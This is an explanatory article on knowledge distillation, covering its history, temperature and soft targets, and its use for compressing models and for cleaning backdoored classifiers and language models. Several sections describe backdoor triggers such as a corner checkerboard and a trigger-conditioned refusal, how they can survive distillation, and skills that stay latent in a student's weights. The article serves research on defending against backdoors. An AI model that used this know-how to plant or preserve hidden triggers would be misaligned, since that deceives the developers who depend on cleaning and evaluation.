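# Knowledge distillation: from compressing models to removing unwanted behaviour

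## Teachers, students and two reasons to distil

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning method in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and presented it as a way to transfer the accuracy of large, slow models to models cheap enough to serve to many users. Developers of language models now rely on it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) cite the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as examples, along with DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning data was used to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

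Researchers also distil a model to get a student that lacks something the teacher has, such as a hidden trigger or a dangerous skill. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) describes distillation as a compression technique that researchers increasingly repurpose for safety alignment, and Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call it a security measure. Whether distillation works as a security measure depends on what the student inherits from its teacher.

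### A small classifier and how it learns

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small photographs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. A neural network can learn to classify them through supervised learning. The network receives the training images with their correct labels, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its answers are close to those labels.

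For each image the last layer of the network produces ten raw scores, one per class, which go by the name of logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The 2015 paper divides the logits by a number called the temperature, which normally equals 1, as it does here. If a photograph of a cat gets the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck, and we ignore the other seven classes, the softmax gives 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck.

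Training needs a single number for how wrong the network's output is, usually the cross-entropy. With one correct label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to that label. Here it is about 0.13 if the label is cat and 2.13 if it is dog. When the target is a whole distribution P, such as a teacher's output, the cross-entropy of the network's distribution Q is −Σ P_i ln Q_i. This is above zero even when Q matches P exactly, unless P puts all its probability on one class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P_i ln(P_i / Q_i), subtracts that unavoidable part, so it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. If the probabilities above belong to a teacher and a student gives the same photograph 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.20. The tutorial *From Squared Error to Cross-Entropy* points out that the subtracted part does not depend on the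 network in training, so minimising either quantity minimises the other. Papers on distillation use both, and with a fixed teacher the student learns the same thing from either.

Initialisation is the choice of starting weights, which may be random, copied from an existing model, or copied and then partly damaged. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, of a model that has already learned something. In the 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues started ten speech models from different random weights, and started each of their specialist image models from the weights of a generalist. Initialisation is largely a matter of convenience when the only aim is an accurate small model. It matters far more when the aim is to remove something the original model learned, because a copied network starts with whatever the original contained.

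### The procedure

Distillation begins with a teacher. The developer either trains one for the purpose or uses an existing one. It may be a single network or an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the developer averages. The developer then chooses the transfer set, the inputs on which the student will imitate the teacher. These inputs need no labels because the teacher's outputs serve as the targets. They can be the teacher's training images, new images or artificial ones.

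The developer then runs every input through the teacher and records the output. For the image classifier, this could be only the winning class, all ten probabilities (the "soft targets" of the 2015 paper), or the ten logits. For a language model, it could also be the text the model writes. Finally, the student trains on the recorded pairs of input and output while the teacher's weights stay fixed. These steps don't require the teacher's original training data, and the student can have a quite different architecture.

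### Model compression, 2006 and 2014

Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil had followed this recipe in 2006, in a paper called "Model Compression". Their teachers were accurate but large ensembles. The ensemble scored a large body of unlabelled data, and one small neural network learned to reproduce the scores. FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge* quotes Caruana as saying he wanted to train large models and then make them small enough for a PDA, a hearing aid or a satellite.

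Fresh unlabelled data is often scarce after the teacher has been trained, so the 2006 paper also introduced MUNGE, an algorithm for making synthetic examples. The blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* gives code for it, which finds an example's nearest neighbour in the data set. The settings include the probability of swapping values between neighbours, a parameter for random variation, and a multiplier for the size of the new data set. The synthetic examples resemble real data closely enough to be worth scoring with the teacher, and their correct labels aren't needed.

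In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana recall that the small networks had 1000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Caruana makes a slightly stronger claim in the FastML post, that the models were 1000 times smaller and faster with little or no loss of accuracy. Both summaries come from a co-author of the original work, and the first, with its "often", is the safer one to rely on.

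Ba and Caruana's 2014 paper had a scientific purpose. They wanted to know whether deep networks learn functions that shallow ones cannot represent, or whether shallow networks merely fail to find those functions when they train on labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a shallow network with one convolutional layer and one very wide layer of non-linear units misclassified 21.8% of the test images after training on the 50,000 labelled images. Their teacher, an ensemble of four deep convolutional networks, misclassified 11.0%. They then trained a shallow network of the same design on the teacher's outputs, using a transfer set of the 50,000 training images and a million unlabelled ones. It misclassified 14.2%, closing about 70% of the gap between the first shallow network and the teacher.

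Some of that gain could be due to the extra million images. The same paper's experiment on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, used no extra data. Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled recordings, so they reused the training data without its labels. A shallow network with 8,000 hidden units had a phone error rate of 23.1% after training on labels and 21.6% after training on the outputs of a nine-network ensemble, whose own error rate was 18.5%. The improvement is smaller, about a third of the gap between the label-trained network and the ensemble, but extra data cannot explain it.

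Ba and Caruana offer several reasons why a teacher's outputs can be better targets than the original labels. A good teacher may override some labels that are wrong. It also spreads probability over several classes when an image is difficult, and "mostly cat, partly dog" contains more information than "cat". Finally, its outputs depend only on the input, whereas a human label may reflect information that the network isn't given.

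They trained the student on logits directly, with a squared-error loss. For n transfer examples, with z the teacher's logits and g(x) the student's, the loss is

L = (1/2n) Σ ‖g(x) − z‖²

They justify this choice with a small example. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 become probabilities of roughly 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student that minimises cross-entropy on those probabilities learns almost entirely from the third class, although the teacher's logits for the first two classes differ by as much as those for the second and third. Logits of −10, 0 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, so the softmax also loses the difference between two cases that the teacher scored very differently. In their tests, logit matching outperformed both KL divergence and squared error on probabilities.

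The CIFAR-10 student had about 70 million parameters, more than the ensemble that taught it. The ensemble needed fewer because convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the image. But the student was shallower, and according to the paper, a shallow network on parallel hardware finishes in two or three cycles, while a deep one must work through its layers in order. A student may therefore improve on memory use or delay without improving on both.

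Some writers now reserve "model compression" for methods that shrink an existing network, mainly pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Neither method involves a student. Papers on distillation still use the term in its older sense, for the purpose of keeping the teacher's performance in a model that takes less compute to run.

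### Two purposes that pull apart

Compression succeeds when the student inherits everything useful from its teacher. Ba and Caruana observe that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly makes the same predictions, including the same mistakes. This is acceptable when the goal is a small classifier, because a student that copied every mistake of the ensemble with 11.0% error would still be far better than one with 14.2% error.

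Cleaning is distillation meant to keep the teacher's useful behaviour and remove some unwanted behaviour. Other terms for it in the papers are cleansing, erasing and purifying. Suppose someone has tampered with the classifier's training data by adding a small checkerboard to the corner of some images and relabelling those images "aeroplane". The resulting network sorts ordinary photographs as well as before, but classifies almost any image with the checkerboard as an aeroplane. Such implanted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the checkerboard is its trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Cleaning has worked if this rate falls sharply while accuracy on clean images stays about the same. A developer who cares only about compression would check only accuracy and miss the backdoor.

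For cleaning, then, the perfect mimic is a complete failure. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, write the difficulty into their training objective. With T for the backdoored teacher and S for the student, they minimise

D(T, S) + λ R(S)

where D measures the disagreement between the two models over the entire input space, R measures how far the student's output moves when a small trigger-like change is made to the input, and λ sets the balance. They call these objectives conflicting. With D alone the student learns the backdoor as well, as one would expect, since the entire input space includes the images with the checkerboard.

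Most cleaning methods train the student to imitate the teacher on only some inputs, and much of their success comes from this restriction. A transfer set constrains the student only on the inputs it contains. On other inputs, the student's behaviour depends on its starting weights and how it generalises. This is a problem for compression, and Ba and Caruana blame a shortage of unlabelled data for their speech students' failure to match the ensemble. But it can help with cleaning if the transfer set covers the useful behaviour and leaves out the unwanted behaviour.

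That proviso is hard to check, and keeping triggers out of the transfer set does not ensure that it holds. Mansurov and colleagues gave language models a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger, then distilled them on data without any backdoor examples. Students trained on the teacher's written text acquired almost none of the behaviour, but some that were trained to match the teacher's probabilities acquired a good deal of it. So the kind of output the developer records matters, as well as the choice of inputs.

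### Two arrangements for cleaning

The obvious way to clean a suspect model by distillation is to use it as the teacher for a fresh student. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. They reasoned that clean images do not set off the backdoor, so a teacher's outputs on them show only its normal behaviour. Their student was only partly fresh, because they copied the teacher's weights and replaced a proportion in each layer with random values. This was meant to break the link between trigger and target class without losing everything the teacher had learned. They then trained the student to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher on clean, unlabelled images. Against BadNets, a simple attack with a visible patch as its trigger, the attack success rate fell from 99.93% to 3.00%, while accuracy fell from 92.76% to 92.15%.

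The roles can also be reversed, so that the backdoored network is the student and the developer needs a clean teacher to correct it. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, made a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network on 5% of the clean training data. They then trained the original network on the same images and labels, while also making it match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image the intermediate layers respond most strongly. On average across six attacks, the attack success rate fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, and accuracy fell by 2.66 points.

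That teacher is not fully clean. Fine-tuning alone, the step that produces it, left an average attack success rate of 37.36% in the same experiments. The student evidently ended up cleaner than the teacher, so imitation cannot fully explain the result.

The two arrangements carry different risks. When the teacher is suspect and the student starts fully random, a backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. When the student is suspect, the backdoor is in its weights from the start, and training may only hide it. Pang and colleagues' half-copied student faces some of each risk. The arrangements also differ in the data they need. Pang and colleagues object that attention distillation depends on labelled clean images, which someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have.

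Some methods fit neither description. In *DUP* (2025), a defence for language models, the backdoored model is the teacher and an exact copy of it is the student. One part of the loss is meant to remove the backdoor from the copy, and another trains it to give the correct labels on clean examples. *TMT* (2026) does something similar for robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Teacher and student again start with the same backdoored weights, but the student is given each scene both with and without the trigger, and its target both times is the teacher's action without the trigger. A suspect teacher can thus help correct its own backdoor, but the developer needs examples of the triggered scenes, which the clean-image methods do not require.

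## The 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean

All of these cleaning methods depend on how much a teacher's outputs reveal about what the teacher has learned. Working at Google, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave an answer in their 2015 paper and based a training loss on it. One of their smaller experiments, on handwritten digits, turned out to be directly relevant to cleaning.

### Knowledge as a mapping

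Hinton and colleagues suggest identifying a trained network's knowledge with the function it computes, a mapping from input vectors to output vectors. People naturally identify that knowledge with the values of the network's weights, which Hinton and colleagues call a conceptual block because it makes it hard to see how the same knowledge could move into a network of a different shape. If the knowledge is the function, two networks with entirely different weights have the same knowledge if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and a student can acquire that knowledge from pairs of input and output alone.

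A classifier outputs a probability for every class. Ordinary training only rewards it for giving the correct class a high probability, but as a side effect it learns to give some wrong classes far higher probabilities than others. In the paper's example, a network will hardly ever take a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, yet it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot". Ratios like this show which classes the network treats as similar, and therefore how it is likely to generalise to new images.

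Hinton named this information "dark knowledge". In the abstract of a talk, which FastML quotes, he says that most of an ensemble's knowledge is in the relative probabilities of extremely improbable wrong answers. The paper makes a similar but weaker claim ("much of the information"), and only for tasks in which the teacher is almost always right and very confident.

Hinton and colleagues add to Ba and Caruana's reasons for preferring such outputs to the correct labels. Developers want a model that generalises well, but the labels don't show how to generalise. A good ensemble has already found a fairly good way, which a student can copy. The teacher's outputs also give the student more information about each example. A label that picks one of N classes carries at most log N bits, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean note in *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk on the same work. With 14,000 classes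 that is fewer than 14 bits, whereas the teacher's output for the same example is a list of 14,000 numbers. Soft targets also vary less. Two nearly identical photographs of an ambiguous animal may be labelled "cat" and "dog", which trains the student towards conflicting answers, while a teacher would give both about the same mixture. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reviews later theoretical work that explains the benefit of soft targets by their lower variance.

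If the number of classes matters so much, distillation should help less when there are only two. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) tested this in *Subclass Distillation* by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A small network trained on the group labels classified 89.1% of the test images correctly, and ordinary distillation from a larger network raised this to 90.1%. They then trained a teacher to divide each group into five subclasses, without access to the original classes, and trained the student to match the subclass probabilities. This raised the student's gain over the network trained on group labels from 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. The new teacher was no better than the ordinary one at telling the two groups apart, so the extra gain must have come from the finer detail in its outputs.

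### Temperature

When a teacher is very confident, the tiny probabilities it gives to wrong answers have almost no influence on the cross-entropy, as Ba and Caruana had also seen. But these probabilities contain useful information. In the paper's digit experiments, the teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse, which shows which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

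Hinton and colleagues solve this by raising the temperature T in the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Higher values flatten the distribution. For three classes with logits 8, 4 and 0 the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Logit 8 | Logit 4 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The ratio between the probabilities of any two classes is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so the first class is about 55 times as probable as the second at T = 1 and 2.7 times as probable at T = 4. Changing T never changes the order of the classes. The distribution approaches uniform as T grows, and all the probability goes to the most probable class as T approaches zero.

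Suppose a student matches the teacher's first two logits but gives the third class a logit of −4 instead of 0. At T = 1 the KL divergence between teacher and student is about 0.001, which is too small to be much worth correcting. At T = 4 it is about 0.031, roughly thirty times as large, so the student has to get the improbable classes right as well.

The teacher produces the soft targets at a high temperature, and the student learns to match them at the same temperature. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

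### The combined loss and the high-temperature limit

Distillation does not need the correct labels, but Hinton and colleagues found that using them as well, where they are available, improved the student significantly. A small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. They tried using the labels to modify the soft targets, but a weighted average of two cross-entropies worked better. In the notation of Müller and colleagues, with the T² factor included, the loss is

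L = α T² H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − α) H(y, q(1))

Here H is the cross-entropy, p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the correct label, and q(1) is the student's output at temperature 1. Both terms use the same student logits. The 2015 paper reports that the best results generally came from giving the label term considerably less weight.

The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance. Training adjusts weights according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each quantity changes. With z for the student's logits and v for the teacher's, the gradient of the soft term C for one example, before the factor, is

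∂C/∂z_i = (1/T)(q_i − p_i)

The 1/T at the front appears because the softmax receives z_i / T. At high temperatures both distributions approach uniform, so the difference q_i − p_i also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. Doubling the temperature therefore cuts the gradient to about a quarter. Without the correction, a developer who tried several temperatures would also change the relative weight of the labels each time.

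The same gradient shows how distillation relates to the earlier method of matching logits, which Caruana and his co-authors had used. When x is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If T is large compared with the logits and there are N classes, then

∂C/∂z_i ≈ (1/T) [ (1 + z_i/T) / (N + Σ_j z_j/T) − (1 + v_i/T) / (N + Σ_j v_j/T) ]

Now suppose that, for each example, the student's logits add up to zero and so do the teacher's. Both denominators reduce to N, which leaves

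∂C/∂z_i ≈ (z_i − v_i) / (N T²)

Apart from the constant 1/(N T²), this is the gradient of ½(z_i − v_i)², the squared-error loss on logits. Distillation is therefore equivalent to matching logits in the high-temperature limit.

The logits 8, 4 and 0 show how high the temperature has to be for the approximation to work. Subtracting their mean gives 4, 0 and −4. At T = 20, the approximation (1 + z_i/T)/N yields 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, which agrees with the exact values to two decimals. At T = 4 it yields 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the last two are well off. The assumption that the logits sum to zero also limits the equivalence. Ba and Caruana had complained that the softmax discards any constant added to all the logits, and raising the temperature does not restore it, so the equivalence holds only for logits with that constant removed.

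At lower temperatures, distillation puts much less weight on matching the teacher's logits that are far below the average. Hinton and colleagues thought this could help because the teacher's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, which may therefore be mostly noise, but that it could also discard useful knowledge contained in them. They left it to experiments to determine which effect was stronger.

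### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Hinton and colleagues trained it on images shifted by up to two pixels and used dropout, which switches off random units during training and so acts like averaging a very large number of networks. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146.

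They then trained the smaller network again, adding only the task of matching the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. It made 74 errors, which closes 91% of the gap. The remaining difference of seven errors in 10,000 is small enough to be chance. Although this student never trained on a shifted image, it gained the benefit that the teacher had drawn from shifted images through soft targets for unshifted ones.

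The best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each hidden layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. Hinton and colleagues took this as a strong sign that ignoring the very negative logits helps a student that is too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge.

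Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, compared the 2015 method with seven later ones for image classifiers and found that none consistently beat it. Researchers still disagree about how to choose the temperature. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that using the same temperature for teacher and student forces the student to match the teacher's logits too rigidly. Frank and Davis also tried unshared and varying temperatures, but saw no difference large enough to justify the added complexity. They often got good results with temperatures of 10 or more, which is higher than most earlier studies had tried.

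That result let Frank and Davis test the idea of dark knowledge fairly directly. At a temperature of 10, their teachers' average output was almost flat. The top class's probability was less than 0.01 above the others, and the lowest classes differed from one another by less than 0.0001. Frank and Davis replaced these outputs with equally flat ones in which all the wrong classes had the same probability. In another version, they kept the probabilities of the top few classes and shuffled the rest. They concluded that the student still learns a good deal about how the classes are related from the tiny differences between wrong classes.

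Those differences are more useful in some tasks than in others. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop outsiders from distilling a model without permission, includes a test with softened outputs as the only defence. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a temperature of 4 made the outsider's student 4.7 points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, the same temperature made the student 1.0 point less accurate, and a temperature of 12 made it 6.5 points less accurate. According to *ADS-C*, the CIFAR-10 teacher had little usable structure among its wrong answers, so softening only diluted the right one. The number of classes cannot fully explain the difference, since MNIST also has ten and a temperature of 20 worked well there.

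The evidence on temperature conflicts for language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a temperature of 1 was best for students of every size from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters. It suggests that text usually has many valid continuations, so the teacher's distribution is informative without softening. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) tested two smaller students on following instructions and found that adding a temperature improved every training objective it tried.

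### Speech recognition and specialist models

The baseline in the speech experiments was a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model used in Android voice search. This network had eight hidden layers and 85 million parameters. For each frame, a short slice of sound, it assigned probabilities to 14,000 possible states, which are small units of speech. It was trained on about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or 700 million examples. It identified the correct state in 58.9% of test frames, and the full recogniser had a word error rate of 10.9%.

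Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten such networks, which raised frame accuracy to 61.1% and lowered the word error rate to 10.7%. They then distilled the ensemble into one network of the baseline's size, using both soft targets and true labels. This network reached 60.8% frame accuracy and matched the ensemble's word error rate. In their slides, they describe this as "6/7 of the ensemble win", and the network needs a tenth of the computation to run. The gain that a user would notice is a modest 0.2 points of word error. They attribute this to a mismatch between the training objective and word accuracy.

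Another experiment used only 3% of the speech data, about 20 million examples. With true labels, the baseline network overfitted severely. Its test accuracy dropped sharply after peaking at 44.5%, so reaching that figure required early stopping. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, the same network settled at 57.0% without early stopping, within two points of the 58.9% achieved with the full data set.

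The paper presents this as evidence that soft targets are a good regulariser, meaning that they keep a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. That description is fair but somewhat understates the result. The model that supplied the targets had learned from the other 97% of the recordings, and the student gained most of the benefit of those recordings without ever having access to them.

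The paper also reports experiments on JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. Training one large network on it had taken about six months, so training a full ensemble was impractical. Hinton and colleagues instead trained 61 specialists, each on 300 classes that the general network tended to confuse, with all other classes merged into a single "dustbin" class. Each specialist started from the general network's weights and trained in days. Adding the specialists raised test accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. The paper does not distil them back into one network, but it proposes training each specialist with the general network's soft targets for all the classes outside its speciality, so that it would retain what it had already learned about them. Methods that try to remove one skill from a network face the same problem of preserving the rest.

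### The omitted digit

In another MNIST experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set before distilling the student. The teacher had trained on all ten digits. The student was the same 800-unit network as before, and it still had ten outputs, including one for 3.

This student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. It recognised 87% of the 3s without training on a single one. Hinton and colleagues found that most of the errors occurred because the bias for the class 3, a constant that the network adds to that class's logit for every image, was much too low. They raised it by 3.5 and changed nothing else. The student then made 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s, so it recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It made 22 more errors on the other digits than before.

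The student could learn to recognise a 3 without seeing one in its data because the soft targets for the other digits all include a probability for 3. That probability varies from image to image. It is relatively high for an 8 with a faint left side or a 5 with a rounded top, and very low for a plain 1. To match these probabilities, the student must learn which features make an image more like a 3, and an actual 3 has many of those features. The student cannot learn from this data how often 3s occur. The teacher rarely gives 3 the highest probability for these images, so the student's score for 3 ends up too low on every image, and adding a single constant to the score can correct that.

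Hinton and colleagues chose the value 3.5 because it gave the best performance on the test set, which weakens their result. A reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, avoids this by setting the bias so that the student's average probability for 3 equals the share of 3s in the training data. Its student recognised 91.88% of the test 3s before the adjustment and 97.82% after it, against 97.43% for its teacher. The student may have started higher than the original because it was trained without true labels, which can only push the score for 3 down when the transfer set has no 3s. The reproduction was a single run, but its final result was almost the same as the original's.

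Hinton and colleagues also trained a student only on images of 7s and 8s, leaving out the other eight digits, which make up most of the test set. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test images. After they lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, it misclassified 13.2%.

The experiment would have failed as an attempt to remove a skill. A developer who left 3s out of the transfer set so that the student couldn't read them would have got a student that read most of them immediately, and nearly all of them after a change to one number. The student trained only on 7s and 8s could be more misleading. A developer who measured its 47.3% error might conclude that much of the teacher's knowledge had been lost, even though a good part of it was already in the weights. A skill that is present in the weights but doesn't show in the outputs is called a latent capability.

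Later work suggests that the omitted 3 was not an unusually easy case, even though digits share strokes. In *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Soft Targeted Transfer Set Synthesis* (2021), a student trained on a teacher's outputs for random noise still classified 87.58% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.18% after ordinary distillation. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), a teacher was trained on three variants of MNIST. Its students trained only on the original variant but still took on its behaviour on coloured digits.

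Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed resemblance by giving random inputs random labels, so no rule connected the examples and a teacher could only memorise them. They then trained students on the teacher's soft targets for part of the data. The students did far better than chance on the examples that only the teacher had memorised. One test used GPT-2, an older language model, with 6,000 random number sequences and 1,000 classes. A student trained on 80% of the sequences gave the teacher's memorised class for 65.2% of the rest, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

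They also repeated the omission in a way that shows how information about the missing class reaches the student. When they removed all the inputs of one class out of a hundred, accuracy on that class stayed high. When they kept those inputs but set the class's probability to zero in the soft targets of all the other classes, accuracy on it fell sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. This suggests that a developer should edit the teacher's outputs as well as the inputs. That is simple for a classifier with one output per digit, but much harder for a language model, whose outputs are words, because no particular word stands for a dangerous skill or a bad tendency.

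Temperature also affects how much memorised information leaks from teacher to student. In a task on modular arithmetic, Behrens and Zdeborová found that students acquired much of what the teacher had memorised at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, where soft targets are nearly the same as hard labels, the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had. So the high temperatures that make distillation efficient also pass on what the developer left out. All these experiments used synthetic data and mostly small networks, and Behrens and Zdeborová caution that the thresholds they found may not apply to deeper networks.

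Outside such simple settings, a student often copies its teacher less faithfully. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found over 99% agreement between teacher and student on MNIST, given enough data, but a much poorer match on harder tasks. In one experiment with a larger network, the student was more accurate than its teacher when the transfer set was small, but lost that advantage as more data made it a closer copy. Some of what a teacher has learned may therefore not transfer to the student, though this won't necessarily be what the developer wanted to remove.

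A backdoor may also be easier to keep out of the student than knowledge of a missing digit. Ordinary 8s and 5s vary in how much they look like a 3, so the teacher's outputs on them contain information about what a 3 looks like. Ordinary photographs hardly vary in how much they look like a small checkerboard in the corner, so the teacher's outputs on them probably contain much less about the trigger. This fits Pang and colleagues' success with clean images, but Mansurov and colleagues' results with language models show that a lack of visible resemblance doesn't guarantee that nothing will be passed on.

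## Distillation as compression in today's language models

A language model is in effect a classifier with very many classes, so the 2015 method works for text with little change. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token in its vocabulary is a class. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

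Each output of a language model becomes part of its next input, so the developer has to decide whose writing the student should train on, as well as what it should match. The first choice doesn't arise when the student classifies photographs. Logit distillation, sequence distillation and on-policy distillation make these choices differently and need different access to the teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

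In logit distillation, teacher and student read the same text, and at every position the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. For a prompt x and a text y, the loss is

L = −Σ_n Σ_a p_T(a | x, y_<n) ln p_S(a | x, y_<n)

Here y_<n is the text before position n, a runs over the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. This is the cross-entropy with soft targets from the 2015 paper, summed over all positions. An early example is DistilBERT, which Victor Sanh and colleagues presented in 2019 as a smaller version of Google's BERT model.

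The training text can come from books and websites or from the teacher. Either way, the teacher has to process every token that the student trains on, and the developer needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a million tokens of text yield 50 billion probabilities. Developers can avoid storing them all by running the teacher alongside the student, or by keeping only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The standard loss compares the two models' probabilities token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary. Someone who receives only a model's written answers doesn't have these probabilities and can't use the model as a teacher in this way.

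### Training on the teacher's text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied distillation to machine translation. Matching word by word did not seem enough to them, because one wrong word can spoil everything after it. They wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole translations. With s for the source sentence and t for a translation, that loss is

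L = −Σ_t p_T(t | s) ln p_S(t | s)

The sum runs over every possible sentence, which is too many to compute. Kim and Rush therefore replaced the teacher's distribution with a single translation ŷ, which reduces the loss to −ln p_S(ŷ | s). They found ŷ with beam search, which extends several promising partial translations in parallel and returns the highest-scoring translation it finds. The developer trains a teacher, has it translate the whole training set, and trains the student on those translations as if people had written them.

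In their English–German experiment the teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, which is much quicker than beam search. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the human translations, so lower is better.

| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity |
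|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Student, human translations only | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Student, with logit distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
| Student, with sequence distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 |

With beam search, sequence distillation closed about three quarters of the gap between student and teacher. But the student hardly needed beam search. With greedy decoding, it translated 1,051 words per second on a graphics card, compared with 102 for the teacher using beam search, at similar quality. Kim and Rush then fine-tuned the student further, deleted 80% of its weights and retrained it. The resulting model had a thirteenth of the teacher's parameters and a BLEU score of 19.1. On a much smaller Thai–English data set, sequence distillation had no clear advantage over logit distillation. The two did about equally well with beam search (13.4 and 13.6), and combining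 them was better than either (14.2).

The best translator in the student's half of the table has by far the worst perplexity, meaning it is the worst at predicting what human translators wrote. Kim and Rush's explanation is that a student trained on single translations no longer uses capacity to model the whole range of possible ones. It translates well but matches the teacher's distribution poorly. On average, its greedy translation accounts for 16.9% of its total probability, compared with 0.9% for the student trained on human translations.

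For open-ended writing, developers usually sample answers from the teacher instead of searching for the best one. They need only the text, so they can use a teacher that is available only through a paid interface, and the student can have a different vocabulary from the teacher's. Generating the text takes a lot of compute because the teacher has to run once for each new token, but developers can reuse the text to train any number of students.

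### Letting the student write

A student trained on other people's text, or on its teacher's, gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, it has to continue from a text unlike those it trained on. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from robotics-style imitation learning, which has the same problem. If the student's error on the teacher's text is ε per step, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² in the worst case, so doubling the length of the text could quadruple the total error.

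Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the responses. The teacher reads each one and produces its probabilities for every next token, and the student trains to match them. The loss is

L = E_{y ~ p_S} [ (1/|y|) Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, y_<n), p_S(· | x, y_<n) ) ]

where E is the average over responses that the student writes, |y| is the length of a response, and D is a measure of disagreement such as the KL divergence. Changing the student's weights also changes what it would write, but training ignores this and treats each response as a fixed text. According to Agarwal and colleagues, that keeps training stable and cheap.

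The students were models from Google's T5 family with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters, and the teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students' summarisation 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did, their translation 1.7 times as much and their performance on arithmetic problems 1.9 times as much. All the students had already been fine-tuned on the task. The method needs some preparation of this kind, because the teacher can give useful feedback only on text of reasonable quality. A student with random weights writes gibberish, so on-policy distillation alone is a poor way to train one, and removing unwanted behaviour often requires starting with such a student.

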